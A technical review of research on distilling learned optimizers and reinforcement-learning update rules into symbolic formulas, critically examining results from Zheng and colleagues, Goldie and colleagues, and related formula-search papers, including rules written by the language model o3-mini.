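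They also distilled known optimizers using gradients from two smaller tasks, a wavy function of ten variables and a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with much worse results. For momentum with a constant of 0.5, R² was 0.83 on the first task and 0.85 on the second. For Adam with both decay constants at 0.9, it was 0.25 and 0.31. At that setting, the 20-step window holds 88% of the weight in both of Adam's averages, so the window's length can't explain most of the failure. Since a search can miss three quarters of the variation in a rule that fits on one line, a poor fit to a network does not show that the network's rule is complicated.

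### The formula distilled from the LSTM

For the LSTM trained on LeNet, Zheng and colleagues give this example of a distilled formula:

$$\Delta x_t = 0.013\,e^{-0.835\,\text{asinh}(t)}\Big(\text{erfc}\Big(\sinh(g_t)+\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\tanh(g_{t-i})\Big)-1\Big)$$

It looks forbidding, but it has three parts that one can take separately.

The factor in front is a learning-rate schedule. For large t, asinh(t) is close to log(2t), so the exponential is close to (2t) raised to the power −0.835, and each doubling of t divides the factor by about 1.8. If t counts training steps, the factor falls from 0.013 at the start to 0.0011 at step 10 and 0.00016 at step 100. The LSTM, like the GRUs, had to track time in its hidden state, but the formula takes t as an explicit input.

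Subtracting 1 from erfc gives an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to −1 through zero. The curve makes the parameter move against the gradient and softly clips the step, limiting its size to the value of the first factor however large the gradients are. Soft clipping also occurs in the GRUs that Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied.

Past gradients enter the expression inside erfc through tanh, which levels off at 1, so a gradient from i steps ago contributes at most |cᵢ|. The current gradient also enters through sinh, which grows faster and faster. A gradient of 3 contributes about 10 through sinh in its own step, but at most |c₁| in the next. A very large gradient therefore almost entirely determines the direction of its own step but has only a limited effect on later ones.

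For small gradients, all three curves are nearly straight, and the formula becomes

$$\Delta x_t \approx -0.0147\,e^{-0.835\,\text{asinh}(t)}\Big(g_t+\sum_{i=0}^{19}c_i\,g_{t-i}\Big).$$

This is momentum with a separate weight for each past gradient and a decaying learning rate. The analysis of the GRUs near their fixed points also led to a weighted sum of past gradients, but the eigenvalues determined its weights. Two very different methods, applied to different recurrent optimizers, thus both led to momentum, clipping and a learning rate schedule.

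This agreement is encouraging, but the formula is hard to check. Zheng and colleagues omit the values of the 20 constants cᵢ, so nobody can run the rule as printed. They also don't give its R². For LSTMs of the same design trained on the two smaller tasks, R² was 0.46 and 0.54, which leaves about half the variation in the steps unexplained.

### Different tasks, different formulas

The LSTM's formula also depends heavily on its meta-training task. Trained on the wavy function, the same design gave

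$$-\,\text{asinh}^{0.89}\Big(\log\big(1+\sqrt{0.01g_t+0.01\,\text{asinh}(g_{t-1})+0.01\,\text{asinh}(g_{t-2})}\big)\Big).$$

Zheng and colleagues interpret the asinh as a form of clipping. The square root seems at least as important, because it keeps steps relatively large when gradients are small. If the two older gradients are zero, reducing the current one from 1 to 0.01 makes the step only about seven times smaller, compared with a hundred times smaller under plain gradient descent.

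Trained on a small CIFAR-10 classifier, the LSTM gave a formula much closer to Adam. Apart from two tiny tanh terms for older gradients, it is

$$-0.02\,\frac{\sum_{i=0}^{2} a_i\,g_{t-i}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{2} g_{t-i}^2}},$$

where the weights a₀, a₁ and a₂ are 1, 0.4 and 0.2. The numerator is a short momentum average. The denominator measures the size of the last three gradients, so multiplying all of them by ten hardly changes the step.

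The functions in such formulas may reveal little about the network. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the frequent tanh terms could reflect the tanh units inside the LSTM. To test whether such functions were needed, they repeated the search without tanh, sinh or asinh for the LSTM trained on handwritten digits. R² fell only from 0.54 to 0.53, but the new formula used the last eight gradients, up from four. Formulas with nearly the same fit can therefore differ in how many past gradients they suggest the optimizer uses.

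### Two measures of an optimizer

Zheng and colleagues wanted to compare learned optimizers with numbers as well as by reading formulas. Their first measure, the temporal perception field, is the average age of the gradients that a formula uses, weighted by the size of their coefficients:

$$\text{TPF} = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\frac{|c_i|}{\sum_j |c_j|}\; i$$

T is the length of the window. Plain gradient descent has a field of 0. Momentum with constant β has a field of β/(1 − β), which is 1.5 for β = 0.6. The recovered momentum formula above has a field of 1.25 when its asinh term is treated as linear. This is lower than 1.5 mainly because the search dropped the oldest gradients.

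The second measure, mapping complexity, is the complexity score of the simplest formula that stays within a chosen error of the network. The table shows both measures for six learned optimizers, along with the loss after training with the network and with its formula. DM is the LSTM design described so far. RP is a later LSTM design whose inputs are normalised as in Adam, and it has one field for each input. "Better training" means that Zheng and colleagues added a curriculum and examples from existing optimizers to the meta-training. They meta-trained the optimizers on a small digit classifier and measured the losses on a deeper one.

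| Optimizer | Field | Complexity | Loss with network | Loss with formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM | 25.2 | 182.9 | 0.23 ± 0.13 | 0.33 ± 0.26 |
| DM, better training | 27.4 | 220.6 | 0.19 ± 0.16 | 0.33 ± 0.19 |
| RP | 5.3, 2.4 | 104.7 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 0.14 ± 0.09 |
| RP, better training | 5.7, 3.1 | 121.4 | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.09 |
| Small RP | 5.5, 2.2 | 80.3 | 0.09 ± 0.05 | 0.10 ± 0.06 |
| Small RP, extra input | 4.6, 2.0, 4.1 | 67.0 | 0.08 ± 0.05 | 0.09 ± 0.04 |

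The fields of 25.2 and 27.4 are impossible with a 20-step window. The oldest gradient in such a window is 19 steps old, so no weighted average of the gradients' ages can exceed 19, even after averaging over several tasks, as Zheng and colleagues did. A field of 25.2 needs a window of at least 27 steps, and 27.4 needs at least 29. With equal weights on all gradients, the windows would have to be about 51 and 56 steps long. Zheng and colleagues set the window to 20 "unless otherwise specified" and give no other length for these results. One of their plots has a field axis that runs up to 35, so 25.2 is probably not a misprint. More likely, they used a longer window here without saying so.

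The window's length matters because a poor fit can inflate the measured field. If the search spreads small, meaningless coefficients evenly over the window, the field moves towards half the window's length, whatever the network does. The R² for DM is about 0.5, so some of its coefficients may well be noise.

Mapping complexity has a different weakness because it depends on what counts as an input. For momentum written in terms of raw gradients, Zheng and colleagues estimate the complexity as half the square of the number of steps a gradient's weight takes to fall to 5%. With a momentum constant of 0.9, that takes about 28 steps, so the complexity is about 400, more than twice that of the LSTM. Yet they assign Adam a complexity of 1 because they count its normalised running average as a single input. The low values for RP partly reflect the same choice, since its inputs already contain such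 averages. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that both measures ignore what the inputs contain.

They also propose that optimizers with larger fields converge faster. The evidence is two comparisons, DM and RP each with and without better training, in which the field grew by only about two steps at most. The spreads in the losses are also larger than the differences between the averages.

### What distillation costs

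In every row of the table, the formula trained the classifier to a higher average loss than the network it came from did. The increase is small for RP. For the last optimizer in the table, the loss rises from 0.08 to 0.09, well within the spread. For DM with better training, it rises from 0.19 to 0.33. Plain DM's formula also ends at 0.33, so converting the network to a formula erased the improvement from better training.

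R² follows the same pattern. It was 0.93 or higher for two versions of RP on the two smaller tasks, compared with about 0.5 for DM. The likely reason is that RP's inputs do much of the work. They are Adam's step direction and the current gradient divided by the same normalising term:

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}, \qquad \hat g_t = \frac{g_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}$$

Here m is a running average of gradients and v is a running average of their squares. A formula for DM has to compute such averages from 20 raw gradients, whereas RP's inputs already include them. This resembles LES, where hand-written equations around the networks made it possible to replace the networks themselves.

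### The final rule

For larger tasks, Zheng and colleagues chose the small RP with an extra input, which had the lowest loss. The extra input, n̂, is a variant of Adam's step direction with six learned constants that change the powers of the gradient inside the running averages. The distilled rule is

$$\Delta x_t = -\sum_{q\in\{\hat m,\hat g,\hat n\}}\ \sum_{\tau} W_{q,\tau}\;\gamma\tanh\!\Big(\frac{q_{t-\tau}}{\gamma}\Big).$$

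The expression γ·tanh(x/γ), which also appears in DPO's drift function, is a soft clip that levels off at γ. The rule clips each recent value of each input, multiplies it by a weight and adds up the results. With a 20-step window, W has 60 weights, which is far more constants than DPO or DES has, but their role is easy to understand. The search produced this structure for all three meta-training tasks and for different random seeds. R² was 0.88.

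Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with formulas of three sizes, and the middle one worked best. Test accuracy was 93.5% at a complexity of 10, 95.4% at 100 and 12.0% at 200, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The largest formula had presumably overfitted the 5,000 samples. The smallest was only about two points less accurate than the best, so a very short formula can capture most of the useful behaviour.

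### Retuning the constants

Zheng and colleagues retuned the formulas' constants before measuring these accuracies. After distillation, they kept the structure, made the constants trainable and continued meta-training on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10. This takes far fewer computing resources with a formula than with an LSTM, which has to store a hidden state for every parameter. The retuning fit into 30 gigabytes of graphics memory and took less than 20 hours.

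The table shows test accuracy on ResNet-50 and CIFAR-10 before and after retuning, for formulas distilled from optimizers trained on three different tasks:

| Source of the formula | Before retuning | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| DM, wavy function | 13.4% | 10.0% |
| DM, handwritten digits | 70.0% | 70.7% |
| DM, small CIFAR-10 classifier | 83.2% | 84.5% |
| Small RP, wavy function | 91.3% | 95.4% |
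| Small RP, handwritten digits | 93.8% | 95.3% |
| Small RP, small CIFAR-10 classifier | 94.4% | 95.5% |

The 91.3% is impressive in its own right, because that optimizer was meta-trained only on a function of ten variables and its formula still trained a network with millions of parameters fairly well. Retuning added up to four points where the structure was good, but it could not fix DM's formulas. The one with the square root ended at chance level, perhaps because its steps stay large as the gradients shrink.

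All three RP formulas ended within 0.2 points of one another, so the constants taken from the network hardly mattered after retuning. Starting the same formula from arbitrary constants, retuning it and comparing the results would directly test whether the network mattered at all, but Zheng and colleagues don't report such a test. The retuned formula no longer describes the LSTM, because its constants are now tuned for performance on a new task rather than agreement with the original network.

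The paper's best-known result also came after retuning, when the rule reached 95.40% test accuracy with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. The best of 12 settings of SGD with momentum reached 95.31%. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the difference is nine images, and Zheng and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. They had also tuned the rule on this task and chosen its complexity partly by its accuracy there.

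The SGD results are inconsistent. The paper reports 95.31% for SGD with a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum of 0.9 and no schedule, but one of its plots shows 78.34% for what it describes as the same settings. The safest reading is that the retuned formula roughly matches well-tuned SGD on this task.

The formula had mixed results on two other image classifiers, both trained on the 100-class version of the data. On MobileNetV2 it reached 75.22%, compared with 74.90% for the best SGD variant shown. On ResNet-152 it reached 78.07%, compared with 80.26% for SGD with a cosine schedule.

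Zheng and colleagues also used the rule to fine-tune BERT, a language model, without further adjusting the rule's constants. The rule beat AdamW on all six language tasks. For example, it scored 91.53% at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, while AdamW scored 89.15%. However, they ran both optimizers at a single learning rate of 0.0005, about ten times the usual rate for fine-tuning BERT with AdamW, so the comparison probably understates how well AdamW can perform.

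### Searching for formulas from the start

Searching directly for a formula may be simpler because it skips the network, but Zheng and colleagues argue that direct searches become inefficient as the number of possible symbols grows. A direct search usually has to train a model with each candidate formula to find out how good it is, while distillation only has to compare each candidate with 5,000 recorded steps.

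The best-known success of direct search is Lion, which *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) found by searching over programs, starting from AdamW. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every parameter by the same amount at each step, and the direction depends only on the sign of an average of past and present gradients. In one comparison, a model trained with Lion classified 88.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly without training on that task, while the same model trained with Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, reached 85.7%. After fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 0.2 points.

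Two papers from 2026 also search for formulas directly, without distilling a trained network. In *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules*, Finkelstein and Brum (2026) used genetic programming on expression trees, as in symbolic distillation, but scored each formula by the error of a network trained with it. They built the formulas from 22 variables and constants, 9 operators with one input and 5 with two. A tree with a single operator can take 9 × 22 + 5 × 22² = 2,618 forms. With one more level there are about 35 million, and with the five levels they used there are about 1.7 × 10⁶⁵.

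To make so many training runs practical, Finkelstein and Brum used tiny networks and only ten passes through the data. They trained three network designs on each of ten known mathematical functions, for a total of 30 tests. The search found a rule that beat the best standard optimizer in 25 of them, and in those 25 it lowered the error by about 34% on average. Finkelstein and Brum report a 44% reduction, but that figure compares summed errors, and one function with enormous errors dominates the sum. Four of the five failures involved the largest network. In the worst of them, the error was 2.4 times that of the standard optimizer.

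The standard optimizers had a handicap, because the highest learning rate tried for Adam was 0.0001, a tenth of its usual default and very low for such short training. Adam was never the best standard rule in the tests. Some of the winning formulas also look odd as optimizers. A standard rule adds a step to the old weight, but Finkelstein and Brum let the formula produce the new weight directly. They list four forms that recur among their best rules, such as a constant plus a multiple of the average gradient, and none contains the old weight. If these are complete rules, they discard what the network has learned and place each weight near a fixed value. That can work for ten passes on a simple function, but it would hardly train a larger network. Finkelstein and Brum call the study preliminary and ask for tests with longer training and more random seeds.

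Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, looked for local alternatives to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients through all the layers of a network. In a local rule, each layer learns only from signals in nearby layers. They listed every product of up to four local quantities that yields a single number, and used a weighted sum of these products as the layer's own loss, instead of searching over trees. To adjust the weights in this sum, called coefficients, they trained a network with these losses and differentiated its final error back through the training. There were 88 coefficients for a three-layer network in which each layer could use quantities from itself and the next layer.

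For the last layer, the two largest terms were

$$-0.025\;\hat Y^\top W_3 Y_2 \;-\; 0.0188\;\hat Y\cdot Y_3.$$

Here Ŷ marks the correct class, W₃ holds the layer's weights, Y₂ is its input and Y₃ is its output in log-probabilities. The first term raises the correct class's score before normalisation, and the second is the standard classification loss, which the method rediscovered. The first layer can't use the correct class, and its formula is harder to read. Its six largest terms partly cancel, and Perin and colleagues can only suggest that the terms involving the second layer substitute for the missing backward signal.

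The full rule reached 67% accuracy on single rows of pixels from handwritten digits, using five digits that were not used in meta-training. Backpropagation reached 71%, or 63% with the first layer frozen. The rule still worked to some extent on a network with a wider first layer, but it performed worse and was less stable.

Perin and colleagues don't fit formulas to recorded training runs because they want a rule that performs as well as backpropagation, and such a rule need not take the same steps. The same argument applies to distilled optimizers. A formula can miss many of an LSTM's steps and still train well, and one that copies most of them closely can fail if its errors build up during training. Retuning gives up agreement with the network for better performance, which suits someone who only wants a good optimizer. But someone who wants to know what the network learned needs that agreement,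 even if the retuned formula trains to high accuracy.

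## How much performance survives in reinforcement learning

Zheng and colleagues found that an imperfect formula copy of a learned optimizer can still train an image classifier well. Errors do more harm in reinforcement learning because the agent's policy determines what data it collects next, so a bad update also worsens the data for later updates. Goldie and colleagues measured how well learned rules for reinforcement learning keep their performance when the trained networks are copied into networks of the same size, smaller networks and formulas. They also had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write rules for the same jobs. They presented the comparison at the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2025.

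### Making the copies

The original networks came mostly from evolution strategies with a population of 64. To copy one, Goldie and colleagues generated artificial inputs, recorded the network's outputs and trained a student to match them by squared error. Artificial inputs cover a wider range than those that arise while an agent trains, and generating them requires no time in the environment. However, fitting inputs that real agents rarely produce may make a student of limited size less accurate on the common ones, and a short formula is the most vulnerable to this.

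Black-box distillation trains one network to copy another. The copy is no easier to read, but the hope is that it will generalise better. In other areas of machine learning, distillation tends to smooth out a network's quirks even when the student is as large as the teacher. Goldie and colleagues made their smaller students by halving the width of every layer, so that these students would lack the capacity to copy details that helped only in the original's training environments. During distillation they periodically trained agents with the student and kept its best version. In their summary, they list distillation as needing no extra samples from the environment, which is true of the training data but not of these checks.

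Goldie and colleagues searched for formulas with PySR, limiting each expression tree to 40 nodes for LPO and 60 for the optimizers. They ran the search for 400 iterations, pausing every ten to test the best-fitting formula on agents. PySR can pick a formula by weighing accuracy against complexity, but they consistently got better agents from the formula with the lowest error, so they used that one, favouring performance over readability. *OptScientist* (2026) uses symbolic regression outside reinforcement learning, to turn a learned model of decisions into an explicit optimization problem. It instead takes the simplest formula whose error is close to the lowest.

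They did not search for formulas directly. The search that found Lion evaluated 30,000 programs for a single seed, and in reinforcement learning each evaluation means training an agent in a simulator. A graphics processor can run many networks of the same shape side by side, but it can't run programs with different structures that way.

Goldie and colleagues gave the language model o3-mini a description of the inputs, the code for a standard hand-written rule, and the score agents reached with that rule. The model returned a new function and a short explanation. The researchers trained agents with the function, gave the model the score and asked for another function. Such a search typically tries tens of functions, and they kept the one that scored best in the meta-training environments.

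### The rules and the tests

Three of the learned rules have no memory, so PySR could be applied to them directly:

- LPO, with the probability ratio r and the advantage A as its basic inputs.
- An optimizer called No Features, with eight inputs: the parameter's value, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients.
- A feed-forward version of OPEN, with 20 inputs. Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, designed OPEN to cope with data that keep changing, networks that gradually lose the ability to learn, and agents that stop exploring. Its extra inputs therefore include training progress, a measure of how active each neuron is, and random noise.

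Goldie and colleagues also included LPG and the original recurrent OPEN, but did not apply symbolic distillation to either because a window of past inputs would have needed hundreds of variables.

They meta-trained each memoryless rule twice, once on Ant alone and once on four MinAtar games. They then used every version to train agents on ten environments: those four games, four Brax robots (Ant, Humanoid, Hopper and Walker), the pole-balancing task Cartpole, and Craftax-Classic, a simple survival game. Each score is the average of the middle half of the results, mostly over 16 seeds, and is given relative to the original network's.

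The 16 seeds measure how much agents vary under one fixed rule, but not how much the rules themselves would vary. Goldie and colleagues ran meta-training only once per rule and setting, as is usual because it takes so much compute. A second run might produce a different network, and a second search a different formula. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better, while the outright failures are harder to attribute to chance.

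The paper presents the scores as charts and describes them in words:

| Rule | Meta-trained on | Formula from PySR | Rule from o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPO | Ant or MinAtar | About as good as the network | Worse on familiar tasks, best on new ones |
| No Features | Ant | Poor, but so is the network | By far the best |
| No Features | MinAtar | Poor, with invalid numbers on new tasks | By far the best |
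| Feed-forward OPEN | Ant | Fails | Fails |
| Feed-forward OPEN | MinAtar | Fails, with invalid numbers on new tasks | Fails |

Symbolic distillation worked only for the rule with two basic inputs. It already performed poorly with eight, although on Ant the network being copied had not learned to train agents, so even a faithful copy would have failed.

### Copies into other networks

LPO's formula and its two kinds of student network had similar returns. All three often did slightly better than the original on new environments, and no worse on familiar ones. Because a full-size student network also improved on the original, the gain seems to come from distillation itself rather than from the formula being short.

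A same-size copy of the MinAtar version of feed-forward OPEN did slightly better than the original on new environments, while smaller copies sometimes did worse. Halving the layers probably removed capacity the rule needed.

Copying worked for only one of the two recurrent rules, LPG. It has about 200,000 weights, and Goldie and colleagues meta-trained it on small grid worlds before moving it to MinAtar. Students of both sizes had higher average returns on MinAtar than the original, but their results varied more, and the same-size student's confidence interval overlapped with the original's. Recurrent OPEN has only about 1,000 weights, but its copies performed poorly. The distillation sequences were only 20 or 100 updates long, a tiny part of the run over which OPEN keeps its memory, so a student can match its teacher on those sequences and still build up errors over the rest of the run.

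Goldie and colleagues recommend trying same-size distillation on any learned rule that has no memory or only a short one, since it is quick and occasionally helps. They recommend smaller students less strongly, because the possible losses are larger and the gains smaller.

### The drift formula from Ant

The paper prints every formula that PySR found, with constants shortened to two significant figures, so readers can check what the formulas do in addition to their scores.

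The drift formula from Ant looks worse than it is. One part of the program divides by the absolute value of (−0.80)² over the absolute value of 0.50, which is simply 1.28. After collecting such constants and writing ℓ for log r, the formula is

$$f(r,A) = \frac{\tanh(\tanh^2 \ell) + 0.98\,\ell^2}{D}, \qquad D = \max\Big(\tanh(0.19|A|),\ \frac{\max(0.5 - A,\ 1 - r,\ 0.53)}{1.28}\Big).$$

The formula meets all three conditions for a valid drift function. The numerator is never negative and D is never below 0.41, so the drift is never negative. At r = 1, ℓ is zero and so is the drift. Near that point the numerator behaves like 2ℓ², so the slope there is also zero. Goldie and colleagues required the search to build its formulas from log r and r − 1 to steer it towards valid functions, but that requirement alone doesn't guarantee a zero slope at r = 1.

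For small policy changes, the formula is roughly 2(log r)²/D. When the old and new policies are close, the average of (log r)²/2 over the old policy's actions is approximately the KL divergence between them, so the formula is close to a KL penalty whose strength depends on the advantage. For advantages between 0 and about 2.3, though, D stays at 0.41 unless r has fallen below 0.47, so the strength doesn't change with the advantage. For bad actions, D is usually (0.5 + |A|)/1.28, so the penalty gets weaker as the action gets worse.

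This shape differs from the one Lu and colleagues found in the original LPO and copied by hand into DPO. The next table gives the slope of the full objective, r·A − f, assuming the printed formula is the whole drift and PPO's clip width is 0.2. A positive slope makes the action more likely.

| A | r | PPO | DPO | Formula from Ant | Formula from MinAtar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 3.58 | 0.43 |
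| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 | −1.31 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1.82 | −1.23 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.43 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.59 | 0.58 | −0.44 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 2.47 | 0.86 |

Unlike DPO, the Ant formula soon stops raising a good action's probability. At A = 1, the slope changes sign at r ≈ 1.13, before PPO stops, and beyond that point the update lowers the probability. This reversal disappears only when the advantage is above about 2.4.

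Both formulas have rollback for bad actions. As the action gets worse, DPO's rollback begins sooner, while the Ant formula's begins later, at r ≈ 0.79 for A = −1 and r ≈ 0.51 for A = −2. The Ant formula also penalises moves in the wrong direction, which PPO and DPO do not. As a result, when a good action has become less likely, the Ant formula's correction at r = 0.8 is more than three times as strong as theirs.

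The differences have two possible explanations. The new LPO network that Goldie and colleagues trained may have learned a different drift function from the original, or PySR may have missed part of what the network does. The paper includes heat maps of the slopes for every version but no fitting error, so it doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. The similar returns of formula and network don't settle this either, because DPO and the Ant formula both performed about as well as the LPO networks behind them, even though they move a moderately good action in opposite directions at r = 1.5.

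### The drift formula from MinAtar

The MinAtar formula, again with its constants collected, is

$$f(r,A) = \big(m\,\tanh|A-0.46|\big)^2 + \tanh\!\Big(\frac{(r-1)A}{\max(1.74,\ A-\log r)}\Big),$$

$$m = \max\big(\min(0.15,\ 0.97(1-r)),\ \min(-0.28-\log r,\ A^2)\big),$$

with a final step that keeps the result from falling below −0.86. A drift function that needs a floor at −0.86 can evidently be negative. Take a good action that has become slightly less likely, with A = 1 and r = 0.9. Then m is 0.097, and the squared term is 0.002. The fraction is −0.1/1.74 = −0.057, and its tanh is almost the same. The drift comes to about −0.055, so the "penalty" rewards the policy for moving the wrong way. It doesn't outweigh the loss of 0.1 in r·A, but it cancels over half of it.

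The formula is zero at r = 1, as it should be, but its slope there is not. The squared term has zero slope at that point, while the tanh term has a slope of A/1.74 for any advantage A below 1.74, which is 0.57 at A = 1. The formula as printed therefore breaks two of the three conditions, and the guarantee of mirror learning doesn't cover it.

LPO's network ends in a ReLU, but the printed program has none. If the training code wraps the formula in the same ReLU, the drift can't be negative. The slope would still be wrong, because the drift would be flat on one side of r = 1 and rise with a slope of 0.57 on the other. The original LPO's shifted ReLU would restore the slope condition, but only in an interval about two millionths wide.

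The wrong slope may do little damage in practice. For most advantages, it shrinks the update at r = 1 to 43% of its normal size without changing its direction, and these agents used Adam, whose normalisation largely cancels a uniform reduction. The main side effect should be on the MinAtar agents' entropy bonus. The drift doesn't shrink this bonus, so its influence relative to the rest of the objective more than doubles.

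Away from r = 1, the MinAtar formula looks more like the original LPO than the valid formula from Ant does. At A = 1, its push on good actions is weak but never reverses, and at A = −1, rollback begins at r ≈ 0.63. The MinAtar formula therefore has both features that Lu and colleagues singled out, even though it fails the theory's conditions.

### Optimizer formulas that do not follow the gradient

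The optimizer formulas are much worse. For feed-forward OPEN meta-trained on Ant, PySR returned a program that reduces to

$$-0.00041 - 0.00014\,\tanh\!\big(e^{|\log m|}\big)\,z,$$

where m stands for the size of one running average of gradients and z for random noise. The exponential is at least 1, so the tanh always lies between 0.76 and 1. The formula is thus a constant plus noise. Of OPEN's other 18 inputs it uses none, including the current gradient and the sign of every average. Nothing in it can tell whether raising a parameter would help or hurt.

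Every parameter then moves in the same direction by about 0.0004 per update. An Ant run has roughly 187,000 updates, so the formula, taken at face value, shifts each parameter by about 77. The network's weights normally start close to 1 or well below it, so it is not surprising that the agents learned nothing.

The MinAtar version of the OPEN formula does use the gradient, but only its size:

$$0.00057\,\exp\!\Big(0.12\,\big(0.86 + 0.76\,p + 1.28\,(\log|g| + s + 0.81\log|m|)\big)\Big) - \tanh(0.0002\,z)$$

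Here p is the parameter's value, g its gradient, m a running average and s the sign of that average. An exponential is always positive, so apart from the noise the step again has a fixed direction. The step is about 36% larger for one value of s than for the other, but s can't reverse it. With p = 0 and both g and m at 0.01 in size, the step is 0.00021 or 0.00015, depending on s, while the noise is typically 0.0002 in size.

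The two No Features formulas have the same defect. The one from Ant is always positive because it is a tanh of an exponential, multiplied by a positive constant. The one from MinAtar ends in a ReLU, so it is never negative. It returns about 0.0015 with no gradient and reaches zero only if the gradient and the averages add up to roughly −4. In all four formulas, the step fails to change direction when the gradient does, as it would in any useful optimizer.

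Goldie and colleagues observed that the search failed to explore so many inputs and settled on "relatively simple, almost constant, algorithms". The measure of fit helps explain why this can happen. The best constant guess for a set of outputs is their average, so a search that can't find the pattern will do best by staying near that average. If the average step over the artificial inputs is not exactly zero, the formula inherits that bias. This would be a small error in ordinary regression, but it accumulates in an optimizer because the formula applies it at every update.

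The selection rule didn't cause this, since a preference for simpler formulas would have made the search settle on a constant even sooner. Requiring the step to reverse when all the gradients do might have helped, much like the requirement that LPO's formulas use log r and r − 1. The paper's search had no such constraint for the optimizers. This constraint would rule out constants, but it wouldn't make 20 inputs easier to search.

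### What the language model wrote

The best drift function that o3-mini found on Ant is short enough to write in one line. With ε = 0.2,

$$f(r,A) = |A|\,\big(|\log r| - \epsilon\big)^2$$

when the policy has moved in the intended direction and |log r| exceeds ε, and zero otherwise. This is PPO's penalty with the ratio replaced by its logarithm and the straight line replaced by a square. It satisfies all three drift conditions, because it is zero throughout the band around r = 1.

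The paper's appendix records the model's attempts. The first was the winning formula, but the code didn't run. Once corrected, it scored 0.975, about half a percent above PPO's 0.970 on this run. The next proposal also penalised moves in the wrong direction and scored 0.941. Another scored 0.630, using a penalty that levels off soon after the edge of the band and so stops restraining the policy beyond that point.

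On MinAtar the model arrived at a different function. With x = log(r)/ε,

$$f(r,A) = \max\Big(0,\ A\Big(\frac{x^2}{2} - \log\Big(1+\frac{x^2}{2}\Big)\Big)\Big).$$

The part in the inner bracket is never negative, so if the advantage A is negative, the product is zero or less and the maximum replaces it with zero. The function therefore has no penalty for bad actions, and nothing limits how far the agent can lower their probability within a batch. For good actions, it reverses the update at r ≈ 1.19, whatever the size of the advantage. The model's comment in the code is "Multiply by advantage and enforce non-negativity", with no mention of the missing penalty for bad actions. Multiplying by the absolute value of the advantage would have kept the penalty for both signs, so the omission may well be an accident.

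Goldie and colleagues rate the language model's functions as the most interpretable, partly because the model explains them in plain language. The MinAtar function suggests that the code is worth reading as well as the explanation, and because the formula is short, the missing half takes only a minute to find. Goldie and colleagues describe the two functions as very similar to each other and to PPO. That description fits how the functions treat good actions up to about r = 1.2, but not how they treat bad ones.

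The model also did well with No Features, where it started from plain gradient descent. Its function for Ant is ordinary momentum with a slight adjustment. It adds the gradient to a blend of two running averages, then multiplies the sum by 1.05 if the gradient and the blend agree in sign, or by 0.95 if they don't.

With feed-forward OPEN, o3-mini failed as badly as PySR, but for the opposite reason. It tried to use everything, and its best function for Ant has ten commented steps. One step multiplies the update by 1 minus the layer's depth, which is 1 in the last layer, so that layer never changes. Another step divides by the neuron's activity score, so a neuron with a score of 0.01 gets steps a hundred times as large as one with a score of 1. The function for MinAtar adds noise to every parameter without multiplying it by the learning rate. The noise starts at a size of 0.005 and fades by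 the end of the run, but on its own it moves a typical parameter by more than half a unit over 39,000 updates.

The prompt may have made the task harder. It defines a running average with constant 0.9 as 0.9 times the new gradient plus 0.1 times the old average, which is almost the same as the current gradient. But the Adam code in one of the prompts follows the usual convention, where a constant of 0.9 gives a slow average. The model's comments mostly follow the code, for example calling the average with constant 0.999 "very long-term momentum".

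For recurrent OPEN, Goldie and colleagues started the model from Adam instead, and the function it found beat the original network on new environments. The model found this function early in the search. The function barely differed from Adam and used the extra inputs only lightly. Later attempts to use more of those inputs performed much worse.

### The recommendation and its conditions

Goldie and colleagues conclude that asking a language model for a formula is almost always better than distilling one, provided the search has a good hand-written rule to start from. The method needs such a rule, so they couldn't use it for LPG. LPG's network predicts a set of quantities with no fixed meaning, and no published rule does the same.

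The other condition is that the settings can be tuned in each new environment. The rules that o3-mini built on gradient descent take a learning rate as an input, and Goldie and colleagues supplied a rate tuned for plain gradient descent in each environment. These rates ranged from 0.00025 for Cartpole to 1.17 for Space Invaders, a factor of nearly 5,000. The learned optimizers and their distilled formulas had no such setting, so they had to produce a suitable step size in every environment. Some of the model's success on new environments therefore reflects information about those environments that the tuned rate provided. The comparison is fairer for LPO, where all versions used tuned optimizer settings and only the model's functions also had PPO's clip width.

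They add that the model's rules will probably do worse than a learned network in the environments used for meta-training, and that networks remain practically the only choice for rules with many inputs. In their summary, the two ways of getting a formula compare as follows:

| | Symbolic distillation | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra samples from the environment | None | Few |
| Time to find the rule | Medium to slow | Fast |
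| Time to run the rule | Fast | Fast |
| Interpretability | Medium | Good |
| Scaling to more inputs | Bad | Medium |

The conclusion about language models is also the one most likely to be out of date. OpenAI released o3-mini in January 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. Goldie and colleagues say that their advice reflects the state of the field and may need to change. A newer model might handle OPEN's 20 inputs without freezing a layer. The failure of symbolic distillation depends less on when it was tested, because the number of possible expressions grows exponentially with their size, whatever program searches them.

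### A new formula is not an account of the network

The recommendation doesn't help show what a learned network does, because o3-mini received only a hand-written rule and scores, not the network, its weights or any of its outputs. Symbolic distillation is at least fitted to the network's outputs, even if the fit is poor.

The distinction is easy to lose because the results can look alike. Goldie and colleagues remark that the slopes of the model's drift functions often resemble those of the learned networks, although nothing guided the model towards them. The next table compares both functions with DPO, which Lu and colleagues did model on a network:

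| A | r | DPO | o3-mini, Ant | o3-mini, MinAtar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
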